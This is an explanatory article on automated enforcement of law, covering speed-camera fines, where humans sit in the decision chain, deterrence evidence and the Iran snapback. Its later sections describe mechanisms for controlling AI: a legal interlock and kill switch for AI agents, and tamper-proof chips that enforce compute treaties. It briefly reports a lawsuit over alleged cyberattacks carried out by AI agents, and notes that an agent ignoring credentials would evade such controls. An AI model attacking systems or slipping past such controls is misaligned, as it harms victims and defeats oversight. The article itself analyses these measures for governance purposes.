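# Automated enforcement of law and policy: systems that detect violations, decide guilt and impose sanctions without a human decision

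## What an automated enforcement system does, step by step

Automated enforcement uses machines to detect breaches of a rule and penalise whoever is responsible. Speed cameras are a familiar example. Online platforms also use it to suspend accounts, and agencies use it to stop benefit payments. Proposed computer chips would also enforce agreements, by shutting down if their owner broke one.

Enforcement described as "automated" often still involves human decisions. According to City of Oakland's *Detailed Explanation of Speed Tickets*, the city began using cameras to send speeding tickets automatically in March 2026, but under the California statute, which FindLaw reproduces, an employee issues the notice. In the strict sense, an automated sanction is a penalty or loss that a system imposes and that takes effect without a human first making a decision in that case. The difference matters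 because much of the evidence on automated enforcement comes from systems in which a person approves each case.

The steps in enforcing a rule can be called the enforcement chain. They are monitoring, attributing the breach to a person, finding that a violation occurred, choosing the sanction, carrying it out, and reviewing the outcome.

### One speeding fine

The Dutch act on minor traffic offences, known as the Mulder Act, dates from 1990. The authorities imposed nearly eight million fines under it in 2024, most of them for speeding that automatic systems recorded. *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* (de Wilde and Nauta, 2025) is the first full evaluation of the act, and one of its examples is a car doing 55 km/h where the limit is 50.

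Automated enforcement needs a rule that a machine can test, such as "no faster than 50", which only requires comparing two numbers. The committee that advises on the act's scope admits an offence only if it is ethically neutral (carries no particular moral blame), officials can establish it objectively, and it caused no injury or damage.

In the monitoring step, a camera measures the speed and takes a photo. Fixed cameras in the Australian state of Victoria measure each speed twice with independent units, and a case goes forward only if the readings match, according to the Victorian Government.

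Attribution is harder, because the camera records a number plate and criminal liability would normally depend on who was driving. Under the Mulder Act, when nobody has identified the driver, the fine goes to the registered keeper, who can be found in a database. The courts allow this only where officers had no real chance to stop the car. The keeper escapes the fine if someone used the car against his will and he could not reasonably have prevented it, if he had rented it out commercially for three months or less, or if he no longer owned it. A signed statement from the friend who was driving does not oblige the prosecutor to cancel the fine. California has a similar system. According to the text on FindLaw, the owner of a stolen car avoids liability by returning an affidavit within 30 days, together with a copy of the police report.

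The system then finds a violation without further deliberation, regardless of intent or fault. It also has no discretion over the sanction, which is always the amount set in the act's annex, halved for offenders under 16. De Wilde and Nauta point out that weighing personal circumstances at this stage would require information that the authorities usually do not have.

Execution starts with a letter from the CJIB, the Dutch state's collection agency. It gives the time, place, offence code, amount and payment deadline. It contains no evidence, though the recipient can look at the photo online. If he ignores the letter, the amount rises by 50% after a first reminder and doubles after a second, so a €100 fine becomes €150 and then €300. After that the agency can take the money from a bank account or send a bailiff. As a last resort, the state can take the debtor's driving licence, put the vehicle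 out of use or detain the debtor. The agency eventually collects 93% of fines.

Review is the last step, and it happens only if the person fined appeals. An appeal goes to the public prosecutor, then to a local judge (after the appellant has paid a deposit), then to a higher court. This is the first stage at which an illegible road sign or a lack of money can affect the outcome. In 2023 people appealed to the prosecutor against just over 6% of fines, and a third of those appeals ended in annulment. The Dutch system is quick and cheap because it leaves nearly all judgement to this stage, which most cases never reach.

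### Where the human stands

Steps in the same chain can have different degrees of automation. *Fits and Starts* (2021), a study of automated machine learning in companies, describes an older framework with four functions (gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting), each of which a designer can automate fully, partly or not at all. At Kent Police in England, for example, staff view every camera offence, and a computer then looks up the registered keeper by itself. Whether a sanction is automated depends on where a human decision falls in relation to the penalty, and there are four possibilities.

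In the *approval* arrangement, the machine flags possible violations and a human decides each case. Victoria has a demanding version. Two officers review each case independently and must agree, and the police must then also be satisfied before a fine goes out.

In the *veto* arrangement, the machine decides and a human can stop the decision from taking effect. For example, a platform might schedule a suspension to start in an hour and let a supervisor cancel it before then. If the supervisor does nothing, the suspension goes ahead, whereas under the approval arrangement it would not.

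In the *appeal* arrangement, the machine decides, the penalty takes effect, and a human then hears anyone who objects. Dutch camera fines come close to this, although an enforcement officer formally imposes them. *Geautomatiseerde overheidsbesluitvorming* (2018), an article in a Dutch law journal, lists number-plate fines, benefit awards and tax assessments among the decisions made without direct human intervention. However, *Vragen van het lid Kooiman (SP)* (2016), a set of parliamentary questions, cites an appeal court's ruling that the Mulder Act does not permit automatic sanctions that leave no room for special circumstances.

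In the *no-human* arrangement, software also decides complaints, or nobody does. Real examples are hard to identify, partly because descriptions tend not to cover what happens after the penalty. *Don't cross that stop line* (2019) describes Indian traffic systems that capture violations and issue electronic tickets "without any human intervention", which leaves open who, if anyone, handles disputed tickets.

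Engineers have a shorter vocabulary for the same thing. A human is "in the loop" when he must approve, "on the loop" when he supervises and can intervene, and "out of the loop" when he does neither. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treated "in the loop" as the present default, and many expected a move to "on the loop" as confidence in the systems grows. These terms are a problem for law because "out of the loop" covers fines whether or not they can be challenged before a judge.

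### Judge, jury and enforcer in one

Separation of functions is the principle that whoever investigates or accuses should not also decide the case. In a traditional criminal case, the police monitor and identify a suspect, a prosecutor brings the charge, a jury makes the finding, a judge chooses the sentence, and a prison or a bailiff carries it out. A system is "judge, jury and enforcer in one" when it makes the finding, chooses the sanction and carries it out with nobody independent in between. It has usually done the monitoring too.

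An institution can combine these functions without software, but the dispute in Grondwettelijk Hof's *Arrest nr. 60/2023* (2023), a ruling of Belgium's constitutional court, involved both combined functions and automation. In July 2021 a camera caught a speeding car with a partly illegible plate on its bicycle carrier. The plate number belonged to Sandrine Drezen, who replied that neither the car nor the carrier was hers and that the plate was a forgery, which she had reported to the police. She still received a settlement offer in November and, in December, an order to pay, which the state can enforce like a criminal fine. Drezen argued that the prosecutor was acting as accuser, judge and enforcer at once, and was pursuing her through an automated system with no human check. The government replied that the order was only an invitation to pay, and that an admissible appeal cancels it and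 puts the whole case before a judge. Courts have often tolerated combined functions where a full appeal follows. The two sides disagreed about whether an independent decision has to come before the penalty or may come afterwards if the person asks for it.

If the person who approves a sanction works for the agency that runs the cameras, a human has made the decision, but the same agency still detects the violation, decides guilt and imposes the sanction.

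### Rules, standards and AI agents

"No faster than 50 km/h" is a rule. The legislature has settled in advance what counts as a breach, and applying it takes a measurement. "Do not drive carelessly" is a standard, because somebody has to judge afterwards whether the driver took less care than he should have, given the road and the weather. Dutch practice follows this distinction closely. Crossing a solid line falls under the Mulder Act because a car has either crossed it or not. Dangerous driving goes to criminal prosecution, for instance after an officer has watched several manoeuvres that together amount to danger.

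Rules can also be unclear in borderline cases. Under American wage law, for example, it can be uncertain how to count the working time of an employee who arrives early or leaves late (Morse 2019, *Government-to-Robot Enforcement*). Timekeeping software has to use some method of counting those minutes, so whoever writes the code takes a position on the law. Morse observes that one piece of code then produces legal decisions for many people at once.

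A speed camera applies one fixed test to every passing car and has no choice about whom to pursue. *Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) suggests that AI agents, which pursue a task over many steps and act through tools, could watch CCTV for traffic violations and issue citations, and may in time decide for themselves which laws to enforce, how, and against whom. Police officers already have this discretion. A Dutch officer, for example, may see an offence and impose no sanction. With a speed camera, people exercise the discretion beforehand, when they choose the offence and the stretch of road. Giving it to an agent would add a step at the start of the automated process. Officials could also ask an agent built on a language model to apply a legal standard, which no camera can do.

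Government use is mostly more limited than this. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024), a report for a US federal advisory body, gives examples of monitoring: the securities regulator uses machine learning to spot suspicious filings and insider trading, and the environmental regulator is experimenting with automated targeting of inspections.

### Sanctions by how far they can be undone

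A sanction is reversible if the authorities can largely undo its harm once they discover a mistake. Sanctions can be roughly ranked by how reversible they are.

The mildest sanction is a warning. Oakland had a 60-day warning period before it issued its first tickets in 2026. In New Zealand, the transport agency (NZTA) may send warning letters during a new camera's first four weeks, according to its *safety camera notices and penalties*. The agency reviews the camera's record before it issues a penalty notice, according to its *how we confirm a safety camera offence*. This looks like the approval arrangement.

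Fines come next, because money can be refunded. After a fault in how some British variable speed cameras interacted with road signs, wrongly fined drivers are to get refunds and have their penalty points removed, according to RAC's *Thousands of drivers wrongly issued speeding fines since 2021*. But De Wilde and Nauta found that late-payment surcharges on the Dutch fine, in practice an example of the appeal arrangement, add to the debts of vulnerable people. A refund two years later does not repair all the harm the debt has done in the meantime.

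A platform can restore a suspended account, but not the business its owner lost. The European Union's Digital Services Act lets platforms use software to suspend accounts but forbids them to decide the user's complaint by automated means alone, so it also permits the appeal arrangement. Losing benefits is worse, since someone who misses a rent payment can lose their home before any back payment arrives. Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which was still in use for unemployment payments in 2025, is also an appeal arrangement, in which software suspends a payment after a missed obligation and the claimant then has to get it restored.

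Disabled equipment is easy to turn back on, but the effects on whatever depended on it are sometimes impossible to reverse. Under current proposals, AI chips would check a ruleset, or list of conditions, and would not run if any condition failed. No human takes part at that point, so the whole process runs without a human decision unless the designers add an override or an appeal.

Detention cannot be undone. The Netherlands still detains people over unpaid traffic fines, but only in exceptional cases where they demonstrably can pay but refuse to, and a judge must authorise it. This is the strictest form of approval. The last type of sanction is physical force, also called kinetic force when it injures, kills or destroys. One defence interviewee in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* works under a national law that requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. According to the study,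 this rules out even the veto arrangement, however capable the technology becomes.

### What the parties disagree about

People disagree about how many automated penalties are wrong, and whether human reviewers catch the errors or just approve them. Karanicolas warns that human review of automated decisions is not always meaningful. It is also disputed whether a hearing must come before the penalty or a good appeal is enough. Some people want every breach caught, for the sake of certainty and equal treatment. Others think a society needs some leeway in how its laws are enforced, and fear whoever controls a machine that allows none. There is further disagreement about whether AI agents can apply rules reliably and stay within the powers they have been given, and who should be held responsible when a sanction is wrong. People also disagree about how severe a sanction can be before it should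 not be automated, especially when it involves force against a person, or when one state punishes another and a mistake could start a war.

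## The case for: more certain, more equal and cheaper enforcement

The case for automated enforcement often begins with deterrence. The expected penalty for breaking a rule is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the size of the penalty. If the police catch 1% of speeding drivers and fine each of them €1,000, the expected penalty is €10. If cameras catch 50% and the fine is only €20, the expected penalty is also €10. So a state that catches far more offenders could, in theory, deter just as many people with a much smaller fine.

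The cameras spread punishment more evenly than the police do. Out of 1,000 speeding drivers, the police fine ten €1,000 each and take nothing from the other 990, who may have driven just as fast. The cameras fine 500 drivers €20 each. Both raise €10,000, but a €1,000 fine can push a household into debt. Mark Kleiman, an American scholar of crime policy, called harsh punishment for whoever happens to get caught "random draconianism", and *Certainty as a foundation for justice*, from the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, presents certainty as a way to avoid it. A wrongful €20 fine also does less harm than a wrongful €1,000 one, although a system that issues fifty times as many fines will probably issue more wrongful ones.

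### Certainty and severity

The eighteenth-century philosopher Cesare Beccaria thought that a moderate but certain punishment makes a stronger impression than a cruel one that people may escape. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin finds that modern research broadly supports Beccaria, with the refinement that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. If so, a 50% chance of a €20 fine should deter more people than a 1% chance of a €1,000 fine, and the €20 fine could perhaps be even lower.

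One explanation is that an arrest can lose someone a job or the respect of family and friends, whatever the sentence. Another is that a harsher law may not affect offenders' decisions because they know little about the penalties for particular crimes, according to *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary by the National Institute of Justice, the US Justice Department's research institute. Neither explanation fits speeding fines well. A letter from a collection agency causes little disgrace, and a driver who has been fined once knows roughly how much the next fine will be.

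Nagin relies on five studies of whether the threat of prison works. Two looked at young people reaching the age when adult courts take over and penalties jump. In Florida, offending showed no statistically detectable drop at 18. In a national survey, young men who reached that age rated the chance of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher, but there was no convincing evidence that they committed fewer crimes. Longer sentences for gun crime in Richmond, Virginia, had no apparent effect either. California's "three strikes" law did appear to deter people with two serious convictions, who faced 25 years or more for a third. Their arrest rates were about 20% lower than those of a comparable group with only one.

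The fifth study is the closest to everyday enforcement. Weisburd, Einat and Kowalski ran a randomised trial of ways to make people pay overdue court fines, and found that the imminent threat of even a short jail term was a powerful incentive. The threat was highly certain, but it was also unpleasant. Nagin concludes that a penalty need not be draconian, but it has to be unpleasant enough to be worth avoiding.

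He also concludes that adding years to a long sentence achieves little, whereas adding to a short one can still deter. This weakens the argument for milder fines, because the evidence that severity hardly matters comes mostly from long prison sentences. Changing the size of a small penalty, such as a €20 fine, may well affect behaviour. Cutting the fine from €1,000 to €20 could therefore lose some of the deterrence gained through better detection.

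The gains may be modest. A literature review by NSI (2024), an American research company, ranks certainty of punishment first for deterrence, speed second and severity last, but describes deterrence effects as typically weak. It cites MacCoun's 1993 study of drug laws, in which differences in people's estimates of the risk of punishment explained only about 5% of the variance in behaviour. Automation can improve speed as well as certainty, since a computer can send a notice soon after the offence. A prompt fine should deter slightly more than a delayed one because, as Nagin points out, it is always better to pay a fine later.

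### What a speed camera can show

Most drivers slow down for a camera they know about. It is harder to tell whether the camera prevents crashes, because authorities tend to install cameras where there has recently been a run of crashes. Suppose a junction averages four crashes a year but, by bad luck, has eight one year. The council installs a camera, and the next year there are four. The number of crashes has halved, but it might have done so without the camera.

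Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and a simple before-and-after count at the camera does not allow for it. An evaluation can do so by comparing the junction with similar ones that had an equally bad year but got no camera, or by choosing the camera sites at random. It should also count crashes on nearby roads, which the simple count leaves out, because drivers may take another route or speed up again after passing the camera.

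Some drivers will not respond to fines even if the average driver does. The Niskanen Center sees a high chance of punishment as an advantage because it separates people who can be deterred from those who cannot, so the authorities can concentrate on the second group. A driver with ten fines in a year is easy to find in a database. However, a rich driver may regard €20 as a reasonable price for arriving early, and a driver with no money may ignore the letters. A system of small fixed fines still needs a stronger sanction for these drivers, such as the loss of a driving licence, which is harder to undo if it proves mistaken.

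### Equal treatment

A speed camera does not get tired, take bribes or single out drivers who look suspicious. If its settings are the same for everyone, a mayor gets the same fine as a cleaner who drives past at the same speed. Supporters consider such enforcement more just as well as more efficient.

In *Governing by Algorithm?*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2022) distinguishes bias from noise in human decisions. Officials who are consistently harsher towards one group are biased. Noise is unwanted variation, such as two judges reaching different decisions in the same case. In the interview *Using Algorithms in Governance*, Sunstein (2023) gives several sources of noise. One judge may be stricter overall than another. A judge may also be reluctant to award benefits for depression but not for chronic pain, while a colleague has the opposite tendency. The same judge may be stricter when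 tired.

Decisions can vary greatly from one official to another. Among the fifteen most active judges in one US Social Security office, the share of disability claims each granted ranged from under 10% to over 90%, according to figures from 2011. Claimants could not choose their judge. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, cite such differences as one reason for governments to automate.

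Sunstein argues that algorithms give the same result every time and so cannot be noisy, although he accepts that they might be biased or make big mistakes. A program that applies one fixed test is consistent in this way, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. An agency that used one to judge careless driving would therefore not necessarily get rid of noise.

His main example of bias, in the lecture *Overcoming Cognitive Bias with Algorithms* (2023) on the American Philosophical Association's blog, comes from bail. American judges must predict whether a defendant will flee or commit a crime if released before trial. Kleinberg and colleagues built an algorithm that used the same data the judges had. They estimated that it could reduce crime by up to 24.7% while jailing the same proportion of defendants, or jail up to 41.9% fewer without increasing crime. The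 judges had released 48.5% of the defendants whom the algorithm placed in the riskiest 1%, and 62.7% of those released were later rearrested.

Sunstein attributes much of the gap to what he calls current offence bias. Judges treated high-risk people as low-risk if the current charge was minor, and low-risk people as high-risk if it was serious. Later research found that judges also gave too much weight to the mugshot, and were more likely to release defendants who looked well-groomed.

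It is uncertain how far this applies to penalties, because bail depends on predicting what a defendant will do, whereas enforcement usually depends on establishing what someone did. The figures are also estimates of what an algorithm could have achieved, since nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Sunstein himself says that algorithms are usually "not spectacularly superior" to people, and that they do better across large populations but cannot establish what will happen in an individual case. Mills (2023), in *The Misuse of Algorithms in Society*, largely accepts his theory but argues that he neglects empirical and technical problems that could lead to misuse.

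Consistency can also be unfair, because an algorithm that learns from discriminatory decisions may repeat the discrimination in every case. Coglianese and Lai reply that one shared algorithm may be easier to correct than a large number of officials. They also argue that an algorithm has no private interests, so it poses no risk of corruption as long as its operators act responsibly and answer to the public. Their argument depends heavily on that condition, since someone who can no longer bribe the traffic officer could try to bribe whoever maintains the list of exempt number plates.

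The equal treatment argument is particularly strong where cameras replace roadside stops. An officer can pull over only a few speeding cars, and the choice may reflect the driver's race or the state of the car. Cameras also avoid the stop itself, which can be dangerous because the officer has to stand beside moving traffic and, in the United States, either person may be armed.

Officials still decide where to put cameras, though, and if most are in poor neighbourhoods, poor drivers will get most of the fines even though each camera treats every passing car alike. An officer who stops a driver can also notice that he is drunk and take him off the road, whereas a letter arrives days later, too late to do that.

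### Whether existing law allows it

Cary Coglianese, an American professor of administrative law (the law that governs how public agencies act), has argued for years that US law contains no general requirement that a human make an agency's decisions. In *Administrative Law in the Automated State* (2021), he suggests that responsible automation might serve the field's core values of expert decisions and democratic accountability better than present arrangements do.

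The most obvious obstacle is due process. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court held that welfare recipients must be able to appear in person before the official who decides whether to end their benefits. Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, it allowed the government to stop disability benefits after a paper review, without a prior hearing. Courts still use the balancing test from *Mathews*, weighing the private interest at stake, the risk of a wrongful loss under the existing procedure and the value of any extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

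In *Regulating by Robot*, Coglianese and Lehr (2017) apply this test to automated decisions. The private interest is the same whoever decides. The government's interest favours automation because a large programme could save a great deal of money by not holding hearings before the loss takes effect. The outcome therefore depends mainly on how often the system is wrong. They think most uses could pass, although *Goldberg* might still rule out automated decisions on state welfare benefits.

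Courts have set no fixed limit on errors. The reversal rate in *Mathews* was 3.3%, and a later court accepted 4.4%, while courts have found rates of around 50% too high. Decisions on rates in between are hard to reconcile. One court described a rate of almost 19% as slight, while a dissenting judge in another case called less than 12% a high risk. As a rough guide, Coglianese and Lehr suggest that an agency could probably do without a prior hearing if the rate is below 5%.

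However, reversal rates miss mistakes that nobody appeals. The Dutch authorities annul about 2% of all traffic fines on appeal, which is well below 5%, but this is weak evidence about the fines that people paid without appealing. Coglianese and Lehr recognise the problem and suggest a delay between the algorithm's decision and the loss, during which people could ask for a hearing. The agency would then learn how often hearings reversed the algorithm's decisions. This resembles the veto arrangement, except that the affected person has to object.

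Agencies must also give reasons, but they often cannot explain why a machine-learning system, which finds its own patterns in data, produced a particular result. Coglianese and Lai expect courts to accept a general account of how the system works and what data it uses, because they already defer to agencies on complex machinery and mathematics. An official who fines a food company for storing meat too warm has to show that the thermometer is accurate, but not explain how it works. The comparison suits a speed camera well but is less convincing for an algorithm that estimates whether somebody is committing fraud, since no second instrument can check the estimate. Coglianese and Lehr concede that few people could challenge such a system without expert help, and propose that independent statisticians review it.

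Coglianese and Lai reject another objection, that officials may not hand their legal powers to a machine. When Congress delegates the power to make rules, US doctrine requires it to give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. Coglianese and Lai argue that algorithms satisfy this easily, because machine learning only works towards a goal that someone has stated with mathematical precision. The need for a precise goal also limits what an agency can automate, since someone must first define vague aims like "reasonableness". Their preconditions for automation also include enough money and expertise, enough data, and data that match the people the system will affect.

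All this shows that automated decisions can be lawful in the United States, but not that they are a good idea. Coglianese and Lai want agencies to compare each proposed system with the people it would replace, and to consider how serious its errors would be. For example, they would let the postal service accept a few more misdirected letters in return for much cheaper sorting, but would not accept more safety errors on oil rigs to save money.

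### The camera or the missing human

Most of the benefits so far come from detecting more violations, and a human could still decide each case. Coglianese and Lai report that environmental regulators might identify up to 600% more violators if they used machine learning to choose which factories to inspect, but inspectors would still visit the factories. In Victoria, two officers review each camera case. One objection to full automation is therefore that removing the officers would not make enforcement more certain, because the gain in certainty comes from the cameras.

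If making convictions more likely does not deter violations, there is little reason to expect that removing an officer's approval would. The National Institute of Justice (NIJ) reports no evidence that a greater likelihood of conviction increases deterrence. Nagin treats the certainty of punishment as a series of separate probabilities, such as the chance of apprehension and the chance of conviction once apprehended, and equal changes in each need not deter equally. The NIJ summary draws on an earlier essay by Nagin, so the two sources are not independent, and the research concerns crimes and courts more than small fines.

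Supporters of full automation reply that deciding each case individually becomes too expensive at high volumes. Requiring human approval makes punishment less certain when there are too few people to do it. Suppose 100 drivers speed past a camera, which records 50 of them. If officers review all 50 cases and approve 48, removing the officers raises the share of offenders who pay from 48% to 50%. If officers have time to approve only ten, removing them raises it from 10% to 50%. Karanicolas notes that the public increasingly expects agencies to do more with fewer resources, and that the businesses they regulate are becoming more sophisticated.

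Whether a state can afford to have an officer approve every fine depends on how thorough the check is. If an officer spent two minutes on each of the nearly eight million Dutch traffic fines a year, the work would take about 267,000 hours, or roughly 170 full-time staff at 1,600 hours a year, which a country the size of the Netherlands could pay for. At half an hour per case, it would take 2,500 staff. If an hour of an officer's time costs €40, a two-minute check adds about €1.30 to the cost of each fine, but a half-hour check adds €20, the whole fine in the example at the start of this section. Small fines for nearly every offender therefore leave enough money for an officer to look quickly at each photograph, but not to investigate every case carefully.

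Introducing cameras usually changes several things at once, including the chance of detection, how quickly fines are issued and the amount of human involvement. A fall in speeding afterwards is evidence for the combined effect of these changes, but it cannot show that the penalties had to be automatic. To separate the effect of detection from that of removing the human, researchers would need to compare two similar regions with the same cameras and fines, with officers approving every case in one region and none in the other.

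## The case for automatic sanctions where people are too slow or unwilling to act

With a speed camera, most of the benefit comes from detection, and an officer could still approve each fine. In some other cases the human decision is the problem, because the people who should impose a sanction may not want to when the time comes, or may act too late for it to matter.

### Threats that people would rather not carry out

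Punishing someone often harms the punisher too. A government that imposes trade sanctions loses exports, and may annoy its allies. Once a breach has happened, the threat has failed to prevent it, so the government may prefer to make a deal. A state that expects this has less reason to obey.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling argued that having no choice can be an advantage in bargaining. If someone threatens to do something he would rather not do when the time comes, others will believe him only if he has somehow made it hard for himself to back down. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling gave the example of the American troops in West Berlin. They were too few to defend the city, but if they died there, the United States could hardly stay out of the war.

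Suppose a state would gain 10 by breaking a treaty, but sanctions would make it lose 30 and the states imposing them lose 5. If it thinks there is a 20% chance of sanctions, its expected loss is 6, so it still gains by breaking the treaty. If the sanctions are automatic and it thinks the chance is 90%, its expected loss is 27, so it is better off complying. If it complies, the other states avoid their loss of 5.

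The drawback is that nobody can waive the sanction. If the alarm was false, or the breach was an accident, the two sides lose 35 between them for nothing.

### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

The United Nations came close to an automatic sanction in its dealings with Iran. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Western governments worried that once the Security Council had lifted its sanctions, Russia or China could veto their return. To prevent this, the Council included a procedure that became known as the snapback in Resolution 2231, which it adopted that July. Any participant in the deal could notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by Iran. If the Council did not then adopt a resolution within 30 days to keep the relief in place, the old sanctions came back. Vetoing that resolution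 would therefore help restore the sanctions.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom sent a notification on 28 August 2025. On 19 September a resolution to continue the relief won four of the fifteen votes, and a week later a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four. The sanctions returned on 27 September, New York time.

Only the step from notification to sanction was automatic. Nobody had to assemble a majority for new sanctions or avoid a veto by Russia or China. But a government had to decide to send the notification, and Resolution 2231 contains no measurable test for when it should. Iran had begun to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, so the Europeans waited about six years. Even then they offered to postpone the snapback if Iran resumed talks, let inspectors back in and accounted for its enriched uranium. Their power to trigger it was also about to expire, on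 18 October 2025.

The sanctions also depended on people's willingness to carry them out, because each state has to freeze assets and inspect cargo itself. The European Union reinstated its own measures within days, but Russia and China declared the snapback legally void.

An earlier attempt had failed. The United States sent a notification in August 2020, but most of the Council replied that the United States had stopped being a participant when it left the deal in 2018, and the other powers ignored the notification.

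The case only partly supports Schelling's argument. The design removed the Russian and Chinese vetoes, and a sanction that one willing government can trigger is more credible than one that needs all of them. But the design did not stop Iran from breaking the limits. This failure may be weak evidence about automatic sanctions in general, because the American withdrawal had already cost Iran much of the trade that the deal was supposed to bring, so it had less to lose.

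Snapback without a human trigger could have depended on a number, such as the Iran nuclear deal's cap of 300 kg of low-enriched uranium. Iran passed that cap in July 2019, when the European governments were still trying to save the deal. An automatic sanction would have given those governments more credibility, but it would probably have ended the deal and cost them six years in which to negotiate.

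### Agents that act faster than officials

AI agents can do a great deal of harm in seconds, whereas breaches of a nuclear deal develop over months. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, November 2026) argues that law works on people through a feedback loop, in which they learn the rules, act, suffer the consequences and behave differently next time. The loop also works for a company, because it acts through people who can lose their money, jobs or reputation. An AI agent has no body or assets of its own, and its developers do not systematically retrain it on the legal consequences of what it does after release. The penalty falls later, on whoever is responsible for the agent. The paper concludes that a sanction after the event has "no demonstrated effect" on the agent's next act.

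Penalties are still useful, because the operator who pays the fine can retrain the agent, restrict it or switch it off, but they take too long to arrive. An agent that places ten orders a second places 864,000 in a day. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a series of alleged cyberattacks by its agents, including one in July against the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. Four months is quick for a lawsuit but far too slow to affect what an agent does next.

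The paper proposes the Autonomy Under Law Architecture, or AULA, which would check an agent's acts before they happen. Each agent would have an entry in a public register that ties it to an identified person or company. That person or company would sign a contract or policy containing clauses that software can test, such as a spending ceiling or a list of permitted trading partners. Before each act under that contract or policy, a component called the legal interlock would check the act against the clauses and then allow it, deny it, forward it to another system for a decision, or escalate it to a human. The other party's software would also check the agent's credentials.

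AULA also includes a "legal kill switch". If the agent breaches a term and any notice period in the contract has run out, the system cancels the agent's credentials and those of every sub-agent it has created. A participating bank would then refuse the agent's next payment. A bank that had not yet received notice of the cancellation would keep accepting the credentials until they expired, so a short expiry period limits the damage.

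Denying a payment above the ceiling prevents a breach more than it punishes one. Cancelling an agent's authority because of a breach is an automated sanction in the strict sense, if no human decides the individual case. The responsible person has still made a decision, but in advance. Blycha and colleagues compare this to an investor who sets the prices at which shares should be bought and sold. A trade within those limits is fairly attributed to the investor, even if the investor is asleep when it happens.

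Decisions made in advance leave gaps. For example, an agent could stay within its spending limit and trade only with approved partners, yet still mislead customers about prices. The paper proposes that software compare such conduct with a standard written in ordinary language and refer doubtful cases to a person. The cases that are hardest to judge would therefore still have to wait for a human decision. The paper also proposes a learning component that could restrict an agent's powers further but never expand them. Restricting them could still do harm, because an agent wrongly stopped from delivering or paying could put its owner in breach of contract.

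The scheme would be weakest against an agent that ignores it, such as one that breaks into a computer through a security flaw without presenting credentials. There is also no evidence yet that AULA works. Trials on a supercomputer are comparing the harm done by simulated agents with and without it, but the paper reports no results. It still calls infrastructure of this kind a precondition for responsible use of agents, which is a strong claim for an untested design.

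### Software that helps companies comply

Automation can also help regulated companies obey the law faster. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, expect AI systems to take over much of the work of compliance, such as testing other AI systems, writing transparency reports, watching for security incidents and reporting them to regulators. This could save a lot of money. They cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation.

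The regulated company uses this software to catch its own violations. The software doesn't find anyone guilty or impose penalties, so this is not an argument for automated punishment. It could reduce the need for penalties, however, if it caught a violation before an official did. O'Keefe and Frazier add that automated compliance works best when regulators also responsibly automate some of their own oversight.

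They also propose an "automatability trigger", under which a legislature would pass an AI regulation now that would take effect only once AI tools had brought the cost of complying below a set level. As with the snapback, the rule would come into force without another vote that lobbyists could block. Somebody would still have to establish that the cost had fallen far enough, and companies would have a reason to dispute it.

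### Chips that enforce a treaty

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for states to limit dangerous AI development when they do not trust one another to comply. A security system called a flexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, would sit alongside an AI chip and could stop it from running computations that break the agreed rules. Building enforcement into the hardware is meant to make it fast and to hold states to their commitments.

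The AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could encrypt the data and sign statements about what the AI chip had done. One state could then prove to another that it had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, without revealing the model. The design would be open source so that every state could look for hidden weaknesses.

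The guarantee processor could also enforce a ruleset. Suppose nobody may train a model with more than 10 units of computing. Each processor counts the operations used to produce a partial result and sends a signed receipt with it. If three chips have contributed 2, 3 and 4 units, the combined result carries a receipt for 9. A processor would then not run any further step that took the total above 10. Training on these chips could not exceed the limit, so enforcement would not depend on an official noticing a breach.

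If someone tried to open the enclosure, sensors would wipe the secret keys that the chip uses to sign its statements, and other parties would stop believing it. The designers could also have the mechanism blow many microscopic fuses, which would permanently destroy the chip. Petrie and colleagues would keep this mechanism separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely. A faulty sensor could still ruin an expensive chip, and an appeal could not restore it.

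Switching off a chip remotely is hard because its owner controls the cables and can block any signal that tells it to stop. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, the chip instead needs a licence with an expiry date, and it stops or falls back on a restricted mode unless a new licence arrives. The sanction therefore takes effect if nobody acts, as with the Iran snapback. Petrie and colleagues consider this the only reliable remote off-switch.

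Rulesets would expire too. A chip might need an update every three months, measured by its own clock, and lock itself if none came. This would stop owners from keeping an old version with looser rules.

### Who may change the rules

The power to change a chip's ruleset could belong to anyone from the chip's owner to a quorum of states. An owner could bind its own chips irreversibly for a fixed period and let others verify this. This applies Schelling's idea that a party can make a commitment credible by giving up the ability to break it, and it needs no international authority. Two rival companies could each accept a limit on condition that the other did the same.

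Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that a treaty should require every member of a small group of major states or blocs to sign each new ruleset. Any of them could veto a rule aimed at it. A majority could extend the existing ruleset, so that no single state could shut down everybody's chips by withholding its signature. However, a majority could secretly extend the old rules for its own chips after agreeing to stricter ones.

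If a new ruleset needed only seven votes out of ten, the other states could outvote a state that held three, and might then slow down the type of chip it used most. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason. But a veto would let the state most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules could be.

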